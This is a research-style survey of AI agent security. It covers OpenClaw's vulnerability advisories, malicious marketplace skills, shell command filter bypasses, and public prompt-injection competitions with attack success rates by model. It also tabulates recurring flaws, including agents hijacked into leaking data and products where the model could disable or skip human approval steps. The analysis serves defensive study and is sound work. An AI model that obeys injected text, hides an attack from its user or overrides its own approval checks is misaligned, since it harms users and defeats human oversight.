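| The agent's context window, meaning all the text the model receives | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider and messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

Just over half of the flaws were in the gateway and the channel adapters, which control who can instruct the agent. One of the earliest was CVE-2026-25253. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), OpenClaw accepted a gateway address from a web link and connected to it without asking the owner. The connection exposed the owner's access token, which let an attacker take over the agent and run code on the computer without having to mislead a model. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability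 notification* credits researchers at DepthFirst with discovering the flaw in late January.

Many of the channel flaws were the same mistake in different adapters. Owners list the people who may instruct the agent, but several adapters checked that list against display names or usernames, which people can change, so a stranger could get in by adopting an approved person's name. Suwansathit and colleagues found this mistake in 13 of the first 190 advisories, across services including Telegram, Discord and Google Chat. The developers had even written a test to confirm that approval by Telegram username worked, which they changed after the fix to confirm that it doesn't. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws.

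The container flaws arose instead because OpenClaw passed settings to Docker, the software that runs its containers, without checking them. Anyone who could influence those settings could give the container access to the rest of the computer. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, because OpenClaw had previously relied on Docker's defaults for isolation.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected all 602 advisories published by May 15 and recovered the vulnerable code for 446 of them. The most common flaw was a faulty check on what a user or program may do (77 cases), followed by path traversal (31) and command injection (30). The last two were also common in MCP software. Zhang and colleagues call these ordinary software faults, made more dangerous by the agent's access to the owner's files, commands and passwords.

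Of the 446 flaws, 146 (33%) were High or Critical. That share is much smaller than among the MCP flaws, probably because OpenClaw also publishes advisories for many moderate flaws.

Although the faults were ordinary, standard tools missed most of them. Zhang and colleagues tested two code scanners, Semgrep Pro and CodeQL, on 217 of the advisories. Together the scanners detected 31%, even though any warning in a file that the developers later fixed counted as a detection. Rules written for agents raised Semgrep's share from 22% to 67% and CodeQL's from 14% to 75%. But when the researchers ran these rules on OpenClaw's full code in June and checked a sample of 50 warnings, only six were genuine.

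### Why prompt injection hardly appears

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the text that the model receives, largely because of what the project counts as a vulnerability. The low number doesn't mean that prompt injection is a small risk for OpenClaw users.

OpenClaw's security documentation has a list headed "Not vulnerabilities by design". It includes attacks that rely only on prompt injection and don't bypass a permission rule, a login check or a sandbox. Maintainers usually close reports of such attacks without action. The same documentation concedes that "prompt injection is not solved".

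Elsewhere, OpenClaw describes a security programme in which "Nothing is out of scope" and names prompt injection as a threat. The two positions are compatible because the project treats injection as a risk to reduce, but won't publish an advisory each time someone shows that a model can be fooled.

The injection flaws that did qualify were mistakes in how OpenClaw handled text. For example, it added Slack channel descriptions, which other people could edit, to the model's standing instructions. It also made messages passed between agent sessions look like the user's own. An advisory in GitLab's database describes a gateway that let outsiders write text into its logs, which someone might later ask a model to read. Developers can fix all of these flaws by removing the text or labelling its origin.

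The best argument for the project's rule is that users should be able to learn from an advisory which version to install, but no version of OpenClaw is immune to prompt injection. For similar reasons, the CVE Program advises against counting bypasses of imperfect detection techniques as vulnerabilities.

An attacker can bypass a restriction only if the owner has one in place. According to the documentation, OpenClaw by default lets an agent with a single trusted user run commands without asking, and the sandbox is off. A web page that hijacks an agent with these settings can run commands without bypassing anything, so the attack doesn't count as a vulnerability. Attacks on the least protected users are therefore the least likely to appear in the advisories.

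OpenClaw's own pages give conflicting accounts of this default. According to the description of the security programme, the agent must ask before running any command the owner hasn't approved. The documentation is more detailed and appears to be newer, so it is probably the better guide, but owners should check their own settings. Under the default in the documentation, the flaws in the table matter mainly to more careful owners who believed they were protected, with the 77 command policy engine flaws affecting those who restricted commands and the 39 container flaws affecting those who turned on the sandbox.

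Direct tests can reveal weaknesses that the advisories leave out, so an agent could have no outstanding advisories and still fail many such tests. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks (55%) succeeded against QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw. The success rate was 86% for attacks that sought credentials and 80% for those that tried to send data out. The overall figure includes attacks with easy goals, such as gathering information about the system, and it may not apply to OpenClaw itself.

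### Why filtering commands by their text fails

Most agents in this area run commands through a shell, a program that interprets typed instructions. A shell may change a command's text before running it. For example, it may replace an asterisk with the names of all the files in a folder. It also removes quotation marks and fills in stored values.

A filter that checks the original text can therefore approve one command while the shell runs another. To prevent this, the filter's developer would have to anticipate everything the shell might do with the text.

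OpenClaw's developers patched three flaws of this kind between February 22 and 24, treating them as separate bugs. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that a command's text reliably shows what it will do. In one case, the filter did not account for an approved program being able to start other programs. Blocking each new way around the filter as it is discovered does not correct that assumption.

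Other agents have the same weakness. In a survey published around July 1, 2026, the security company Adversa AI found that attackers could get past the command filters of 10 of 11 open-source agents. The survey did not include OpenClaw. Paganini (2026), in *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents*, lists Cline and OpenHands among the ten. Like Suwansathit and colleagues, Adversa AI's *GuardFall* attributes the weakness to the filter inspecting different text from what the shell executes. The one exception, Continue, evaluates a command in several stages and blocked every bypass in the tests, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

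Adversa AI sells security for AI systems, but its main finding is easy to believe given OpenClaw's record. To take over any of the ten agents, an attacker must first get it to request a harmful command, perhaps through prompt injection. The filter is supposed to block that command, but in these agents it may not.

A May 2026 post on OpenClaw's blog concedes that "String matching is not enough". OpenClaw now looks inside some commands that start other commands, and it refuses some forms it can't interpret. This is better than matching text, but the documentation warns that command approvals don't cover every way a program can load code, and recommends a sandbox for strong protection. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest starting approved programs directly, without a shell, so that nothing rewrites the command between the check and its execution. Owners would still have to choose carefully which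 programs to approve.

### Malicious skills

An OpenClaw skill is a folder of instructions for the agent, sometimes with programs attached. Anyone can publish one on ClawHub, the project's marketplace. OpenClaw adds a skill's instructions to the model's prompt. In the version that Suwansathit and colleagues studied, the model couldn't distinguish these instructions from ones the owner had written.

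One skill supposedly fetched financial data from Yahoo. Its instructions required the user to install a helper program first, which was malware. The agent passed this on as a normal requirement, and a user who trusted the agent might then install the program themselves. OpenClaw's command filter couldn't prevent this, because the agent never had to run the malicious command itself.

Li and colleagues cite an audit by Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or about 12%. That percentage doesn't measure how often malicious skills were installed. Later reports raised the number of malicious skills to 1,184 as the investigation widened.

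OpenClaw's 28 advisories on plugins and skills barely reflect the scale of this problem because they cover flaws in how OpenClaw installs and loads add-ons. A malicious skill doesn't need such a flaw, since the owner installs a stranger's instructions and the agent follows them. Updating OpenClaw doesn't remove the skill, so the marketplace has to find it and warn people who already have it.

ClawHub now scans skills and plugins and can block downloads of releases it has marked as malicious. In one month, the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation issues, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. Looser rules would reduce these false alarms but let more malware through. People can also install add-ons from elsewhere, which ClawHub can't block.

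### Problems that users report

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) looked for reports of security problems in what OpenClaw's users and developers wrote. They used two language models to pick out possible reports from more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026, then checked these by hand and kept 162. They also kept 180 of the 358 GitHub issues with a security label.

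The researchers gave these 342 reports 521 weakness labels of 59 types from the CWE catalogue. Most concerned access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection or unsafe execution. Access control also dominates the advisories, so at least one of OpenClaw's main problems shows up in two quite different sources.

The Reddit posts also describe problems with how people set up their agents. One post described a gateway open to the internet, a disabled sandbox, passwords stored as plain text and too little logging. Another described how an agent might read a settings file while helping with a project and repeat the secret keys in its answer. These problems can occur without a bug in OpenClaw, and an update might not fix them.

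Akhond and colleagues caution that a label means only that a report contains evidence of a weakness, and they didn't confirm that attackers could exploit it. Reddit users are unlikely to notice a subtle mistake in how OpenClaw compares usernames, while a researcher reading the code may never see how carelessly people store their passwords. The two records cover different parts of the problem, so it would make little sense to add their totals.

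### What a high count means

Steinberger attributes many of the reports to attention. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's blog, he writes that "Every CVE against OpenClaw is a career trophy". Between January 10 and April 30, the project received 1,309 reports, published 535 as advisories and closed 746 (57%) as invalid. Reports rated critical had the highest rejection rate, with 14 published and 95 rejected. Some listed as a flaw the agent's ability to run commands, which it is designed to do.

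These figures show that the number of reports is a poor measure of OpenClaw's security. They are weaker evidence about the quality of the reports, because the maintainers applied their own definition of a vulnerability, under which a working prompt injection attack can count as invalid. Steinberger doesn't say how many of the 746 described such attacks.

The 535 advisories that the project accepted reflect weak software as well as close scrutiny. Researchers found the flaws sooner because so many were looking, but the flaws were already in the code. Some were basic. For example, OpenClaw identified people by names they could change, even though the messaging services' documentation explained which identifiers were permanent. OpenClaw also grew from one person's weekend project into a very popular program within about three months, and Li and colleagues note that it had no security response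 team in its early months.

The advisory count also exaggerates the number of separate problems, since 13 advisories came from one mistake about names and three from one assumption about commands. Many other flaws matter only when several people share an agent. OpenClaw's developers designed each agent for one trusted person, and Steinberger writes that most of the project's security work addresses threats from shared use that most users never face. But a stranger who impersonates an approved sender is a threat even when an agent has only one user.

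The project has been publishing advisories more slowly. It published 150 in the last 12 days of February, but only about 65 per half-month from mid-April to mid-May. Steinberger attributes a similar fall in incoming reports to better security. He may be right, but OpenClaw's popularity also grew more slowly over the same period, and researchers may have moved on to newer targets.

By May, OpenClaw had turned earlier advisories and other findings into 148 automated rules that check each proposed code change. If new advisories keep describing the same mistakes despite these rules, that will be stronger evidence of weak software than the total number of advisories. A short list of advisories is also weak evidence that a product is secure, because some vendors, such as AWS with Amazon Q, have fixed flaws without assigning a CVE.

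## Public competitions to attack agents

OpenClaw's 602 advisories show how many flaws people found in it, but not how often an attack would succeed. Public competitions can measure attack success rates because their organisers also count failed attacks.

In a public competition, all entrants attack the same scenarios, whereas bug bounty hunters choose their own targets. Software checks whether each attack succeeded, and entrants can change their approach after each failure. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that security tests have to keep changing in this way because real attackers tailor their methods to the target.

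Early contests were mostly about chatbots. The AI Village, which organises events at DEF CON, held a series of Generative Red Team challenges there. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 capture-the-flag contest at SaTML, an academic conference, where entrants could submit both defences to protect a secret in a model's instructions and attacks to extract it. Interest has since moved to agents. The AI Village's first poster track at DEF CON, in August 2026, was on attacks against agents, according to its *Poster Archive*.

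### The 2025 challenge: 1.8 million attempts on 22 models

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a competition to attack AI agents from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made about 1.8 million attempts to break agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the results, describes 44 scenarios. Entrants had to make a medical clerk's assistant reveal another patient's records in one scenario, and get a sales agent to charge ten times the legal price for insulin in another. The tools were simulated, and entrants did not know which model they were attacking.

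About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.5%. Gray Swan (2025) published the results by model, including these:

| Model | Attempts | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98,403 | 1,819 | 1.85% |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| o1 | 80,895 | 2,073 | 2.56% |
| Grok 2 | 83,715 | 3,470 | 4.15% |
| o3-mini | 72,599 | 3,073 | 4.23% |
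| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models at their developers' request, so readers can't use almost a third of the ranking to choose a model.

People also describe the same contest as having a 100% success rate. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives both that figure and a rate of one violation in every 25 chats. Both are roughly right. The 100% means that somebody eventually made every model misbehave in every way the organisers had specified, while the table shows how many tries it took. With almost 2,000 people trying for a month, 100% is not very surprising, and it is little help in judging which model is safer.

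Indirect prompt injection had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The combined average is 12.7%, so these percentages must use a smaller denominator than all attempts and can't be compared with the rates in the table. But the large gap between them suggests that agents are particularly vulnerable to text that arrives through a tool.

### LLMail-Inject: getting an email past every defence

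Microsoft researchers included separate software for detecting attacks in LLMail-Inject, a contest to hijack a simulated email assistant. The scenarios in Gray Swan's challenge had no such software. LLMail-Inject began three months before Gray Swan's challenge and ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Its 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails, of which 208,095 were distinct.

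An attack succeeded only if it got through four steps:

1. The assistant's search retrieved the attacker's email.
2. The defences failed to flag it.
3. The model called the tool for sending email, which the user had not asked for.
4. The model filled in the recipient and the content that the organisers had specified.

Entrants knew which defences they faced but couldn't see what the model wrote. Of about 371,000 emails in the first phase, the search retrieved 362,000, and the defences missed 180,000 of those. Only 7,200 of these made the model call the tool, and about 3,000, less than 1% of all the emails, produced a call with every detail correct.

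The emails that the defences caught were better at controlling the model. The organisers ran the model on these too, and 19% made it call the tool, compared with 4% of the emails that escaped detection. Attackers therefore face a trade-off, because wording that controls a model well also tends to be easier to detect.

In the hardest scenario, entrants had to steal a profit forecast from another email. Abdelnabi and colleagues report what share of the teams that attempted it against GPT-4o-mini eventually succeeded:

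| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for suspicious text | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker, which checks the model's internal activity for a change of task | 44.0% |
| A second language model acting as judge | 31.8% |
| All of them together | 16.6% |

Counting teams rather than emails is sensible here because one persistent team can submit thousands of failed emails and make a weak defence look strong. Across all scenarios in the first phase, teams that beat the classifier failed 89 times on average before their first success, while teams that beat the judge failed 506 times. These averages exclude teams that gave up, so they understate the difficulty. Still, 506 emails is not many for an attacker who can automate the work.

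The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase, and nobody got past the full combination of defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, though the second phase drew only a quarter as many submissions as the first. The organisers also changed the classifier, the judge, the model's instructions and several other things at once, so they can't tell which change helped most.

### The 2026 results: attacks that the user doesn't notice

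Gray Swan's next large contest required entrants to hijack an agent and also hide the attack from the user, who might stop the agent if its answer mentioned something odd. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also scored whether the final answer revealed the attack.

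Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, was at 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate at 8.5%. Entrants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

The rules favoured the attackers in some ways. Entrants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked vendors to turn off any extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their attack success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn.

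That is only partly convincing, because the rates count every draft an entrant tried, while an attacker would send the version that worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the model they had originally broken, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 mostly reflects how long it takes to find an attack, and much less how reliably that attack works afterwards.

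Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that used simulated tools, but in only 2.5% against coding agents. The organisers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, and they suspect that these scenarios looked more like the material developers use in safety training. If so, artificial scenarios may make agents seem weaker than they are.

### What a 1% success rate means over many attempts

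If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose that half of the scenarios have a success rate of 2% and the other half are unbreakable. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario succeeds is only 43%, because extra attempts on the unbreakable ones never succeed.

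According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 at a rate of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% within ten, close to the measured figure, but 99% within 100.

Learning has the opposite effect, because a person who fails can study the agent's response and reword the attack, so later attempts may have a better chance. The same person can also reuse an attack that works. In the 2026 contest, successes against some models jumped when entrants found an attack that worked in many scenarios. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that successes continued at a roughly constant rate overall, with no sign of a plateau.

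Entrants also vary in skill, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. An average over all entrants therefore doesn't show how well a beginner would do, and it may understate what the best attackers could do.

Dziemian argues that even a 0.5% success rate is worrying because an agent may read thousands of outside documents a day. But the rate applies to attacks, and nearly all of those documents are harmless. The more serious case is an attacker who sends one malicious email to 10,000 agents. At 0.5%, the expected number of successes is 50, whether or not the attempts are independent. If all of the agents run the same model in the same harness, the email will probably fail on nearly all of them or work on thousands, rather than work on about 50.

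### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker doesn't need to develop a separate attack for each model. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their contest and tried them on all 13 models in the contest and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. But none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

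The researchers infer that attacks on well-defended models exploit something basic about how all of these models follow instructions, whereas weaker models also fall for cruder tricks. Copying may explain part of the pattern, because entrants could take an attack that had already worked on an easier model and try it on Opus 4.5. Any copied attack that succeeded there was therefore already known to work on another model. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated their figures. But copying is unlikely to explain why attacks on weak models failed so completely on Opus 4.5, so at least the difference in difficulty seems real.

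One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It made planted text appear to have special authority over the model. One entrant wrote all 63 versions of it. A developer who trained a model to resist this template would remove a large share of the successful attacks on some models, but would learn little about how the model handles a new one.

Attacks in the 2025 challenge had also transferred between models, especially models from the same developer. This matters to companies that use one model to check another's work, because if both models share a weakness, an attack that works on the agent may also work on the model checking it.

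Attacks can also work on newer models than the ones they were written for. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attacks in LLMail-Inject on newer models and measured how often the models sent an unauthorised email. The rate was 58% for GPT-4o, 47% for GPT-5 mini and 22.8% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. In several existing tests of agents, attacks had succeeded against GPT-5 no more than 0.2% of the time. Most of those tests rely on a few fixed attack templates, whereas many of the emails in LLMail-Inject read like ordinary messages from a colleague, and the newer models had more trouble with those.

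### Why defences that pass fixed tests still fail

GPT-5's two scores illustrate a wider problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with methods that adapted to it, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

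In a contest with over 500 people, the human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including all of those in which a fixed set of attacks had failed every time. Fixed attacks beat the spotlighting defense as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that kept adjusting its attacks beat it more than 95% of the time. Similarly, in LLMail-Inject, more than half of the teams got past spotlighting in the hardest scenario.

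Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all, rather than how much effort it would take. They also tested the defences one at a time. A company that combines several may do better, as the second phase of LLMail-Inject suggests, and a defence that makes attacks harder is useful even if it eventually fails. But an attack success rate near zero on a fixed test shows very little about how well a defence would resist a determined attacker.

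### Whether stronger models resist better

In both the 2025 and 2026 contests, a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with models' scores on a difficult science test and found a correlation of −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

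Stronger models from the same developer resisted attacks better. Among the Claude 4.5 models, Opus was the most resistant, followed by Sonnet and then Haiku. When the researchers replayed the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

Results from July 2026 show much more progress for some developers than others. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic's report on the model:

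| Model | Chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Sol was the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models but barely more resistant than GPT-5.5, so a newer and stronger model isn't necessarily safer. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model on the same benchmark.

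There are reasons to be careful with this ranking. TechFeed reports that Anthropic helped develop the benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios after Claude models had nearly reached the limit of the previous one. Developers also receive the contest attacks on their own models, partly to train against them. The organisers hold some data back to keep the test fair, but a model trained on one season's attacks will probably do better on similar attacks than on new kinds. Low scores on existing attacks are also the sort of evidence that Nasr and colleagues found unreliable.

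The same caution applies to browser agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios using Anthropic's own software. Within weeks, Zenity presented zero-click attacks on five browser agents, including Claude in Chrome. These results can both be true, since Zenity's attacks may have worked against other models or exploited flaws in the surrounding software. But users are exposed to flaws anywhere in the product, and the test covered only certain attacks.

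Small models are still easy to hijack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a November study, tested attacks hidden in documents that a model uses to write compliance paperwork. The attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three small open-weight models, compared with 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 resisted 98% of attempts to steal data, so some other kind of attack must have worked on it far more often. The models differ in size, age and training, and the study can't separate the effects of each.

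Rankings can also change with the testing method. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report on closed models, Conley and Chang (2026) found that the models ranked differently when tested with single prompts than with longer conversations. Gray Swan's 2026 contest allowed only one turn, so its results may not hold for an attacker who can keep talking to an agent.

The contests also leave out much of the harness. The organisers supplied the agents' surroundings, so no entrant could have discovered, for example, that Gemini CLI trusted a stranger's settings. Gray Swan has begun to address this. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November about a model from the developer Reflection, the injection contest ran repeatedly through August 2026, and Gray Swan is now offering large prizes in a three-week public bounty for indirect prompt injections against production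 agent harnesses. Entrants will attack software that people use, along with any protections its makers have added.

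## Which kinds of flaw recur

Researchers have hijacked email assistants, browser extensions and build pipelines by exploiting a fairly small number of kinds of flaw. The table below shows which of seven kinds appear in each of the main cases. A tick means that published accounts establish the flaw as part of the attack, and a blank means only that they don't.

Two of the cases come from GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database. The first involves Context7, an MCP server that supplies documentation to coding agents. Attackers could plant instructions in it that made an agent leak credentials and delete files. The second involves MoviePilot, an open-source program whose agent reads web pages and torrent listings and has an unrestricted tool for running commands.

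| Case | Untrusted text treated as instruction | Excessive permissions | Exposed credentials | Open route for data to leave | Ordinary injection bug | Trusted configuration outsiders can change | Poisoned memory or add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | |
| ForcedLeak and SalesBleed (Agentforce) | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| ClaudeBleed and the forged click (Claude for Chrome) | | | | | | | |
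| AgentCorruption (AWS AgentCore) | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| GitHub Copilot changing its own settings | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | |
| Cline's coding assistant | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Comment and Control (Claude Code Security Review) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Gemini CLI running unattended | ✓ | | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| OpenAI's two-stage Codex workflow | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | |
| Cline's issue agent | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
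| Anthropic's Git server | | | | | ✓ | | |
| DNS rebinding against local MCP servers | | | | | | | |
| GhostJacking (Cloudflare logs) | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | |
| OpenClaw's advisories and malicious skills | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Context7 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| MoviePilot | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | |

These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the column totals don't show how common each flaw is. The combinations of flaws are more informative. An agent obeyed untrusted text in 12 of the 16 cases, and all 12 also involved at least one other flaw. This is partly because researchers rarely publish prompt injections that achieve nothing, but the overlap also means that a defender usually has a second place to stop the attack.

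Two rows are blank because none of the seven classes covers a failure to check who is making a request. Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a click came from a person, and the official MCP libraries didn't check which website a request came from. OpenClaw had a similar flaw because it identified people by names they could change. Such failures are unrelated to how a model reads text, and recur often enough to deserve their own class.

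Some products also let the model approve its own actions, so their approval steps offer little protection. GitHub Copilot could turn off approval requests by editing a file. In August 2026, Amazon disclosed a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for building agents, that let a crafted prompt skip the step where a person consents to running code. MoviePilot's agent could mark a dangerous command as already confirmed.

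### What 295 GitHub advisories show

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of flaws. The researchers searched GitHub's advisory database for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "mcp", and found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. Two closely related CWE labels for command injection appeared 41 times in total. Code injection appeared 24 times, and unsafe deserialisation, in which a program loads stored data in a way that can run code, appeared 22 times. The researchers found no new class of coding weakness.

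That finding is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from counting labels the advisories already carried, and a catalogue of known weaknesses can't reveal an unknown one. The catalogue has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, but people rarely use it. GCVE listed only 19 vulnerabilities under it in mid-October 2026. Advisory writers probably prefer to label the final damage, such as command injection, rather than how the attacker got in.

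To see what the CWE labels missed, Shifat and colleagues relabelled 100 of the advisories using the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). They excluded 35 advisories about software that had little to do with language models, then drew the 100 at random from the remaining 260. Two researchers labelled each advisory independently, then resolved their disagreements.

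| Risk in OWASP's 2025 list | Meaning | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Weak or compromised models, data, tools or dependencies | 44 |
| Excessive agency | The model has too much autonomy or permission | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Private data leaks | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | An attacker can exhaust resources or run up costs | 17 |
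| Improper output handling | Software uses the model's output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | An attacker tampers with training or stored data | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical indexes used to search text | 1 |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories had several labels. Of the 18 that involved prompt injection, ten also involved excessive agency and ten involved improper output handling. Seven had all three labels. In one of these, an attacker's text influenced the arguments that a model passed to a tool, the software didn't check those arguments, and they reached code that could run commands.

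With a sample of this size, the gap between excessive agency and prompt injection could easily be due to chance. The supply chain figure, 44%, is clearly higher but hard to interpret. GitHub's advisories mostly concern packages that other developers build on, so almost any flaw in one could count as a supply chain risk, even if no attacker had tampered with the package.

### One advisory, classified twice

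spacy-llm is a library for adding language models to text-processing software. It builds prompts from templates, which work like form letters with blanks for the software to fill in. Some template languages can also run code. In version 0.7.2, an attacker who controlled the template could run any code on the machine. Version 0.7.3 fixed this.

GCVE's *GHSA-793v-gxfp-9q9h* (2025), a copy of the advisory, rates the spacy-llm flaw High and gives it two CWE labels, one for code injection and one for template engines. A developer can use these labels to look for the same mistake elsewhere. But neither label shows that the template produces a prompt for a language model, and the advisory's one-sentence description mentions a model only in the product's name. A company that uses spacy-llm inside an agent couldn't tell from the record whether a stranger could reach the template through the agent.

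Shifat and colleagues use the same advisory as an example of supply chain risk. That label is useful to companies that depend on the faulty code but didn't write it. It is much less useful to a developer trying to fix the code, because a tampered model or a malicious package would get the same label.

Neither system makes clear whether the attack needs the model. Shifat and colleagues describe the attack as passing through model-generated content, but the advisory mentions only the template. If the attacker controls the template directly, the code can run while the software is building the prompt, before the model receives anything, and the flaw would be an ordinary bug in AI software.

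### Flaws that need the model

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, built a dataset called LiLCVE around this distinction. They collected 2,888 known vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components covered by huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. Five researchers then traced how an attacker would exploit each one.

Of 2,888 flaws, researchers judged 2,772 unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116, an attacker could exploit 41 only by going through a model, while the other 75 were in the software around it. Langroid, a framework for building agents, had a flaw of the first kind, in which an attacker could get its agent to write a malicious expression that the software then evaluated. Hugging Face's Transformers library had one of the second kind, which let a doctored model file run code when someone loaded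 it, without the model producing any output.

Most of the 41 model-dependent flaws came from how the software handled the model's output. In 20 cases it ran code or expressions the model had written, and in seven it ran the model's database queries. Another seven involved the agent's choice of tools or arguments. In the last seven, the software displayed or interpreted the output unsafely.

About two-thirds of the 41 flaws had familiar CWE labels for injection or code execution, so models could still be essential to some of the attacks even though GitHub's advisories show no new CWE class. Ma and colleagues rated 51% of the 41 critical, a larger share than in any comparison group. The direction of this difference is more reliable than its size, because the paper gives conflicting figures for the size and 41 flaws is a small set.

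The model-dependent flaws were also harder to repair. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of an AI repair tool and a model. On average, the combinations fixed about 26% of these flaws, 11 percentage points below the rate for flaws in the surrounding software. Other differences between the two groups of flaws may explain part of the gap, since it narrowed when the researchers controlled for several factors at once.

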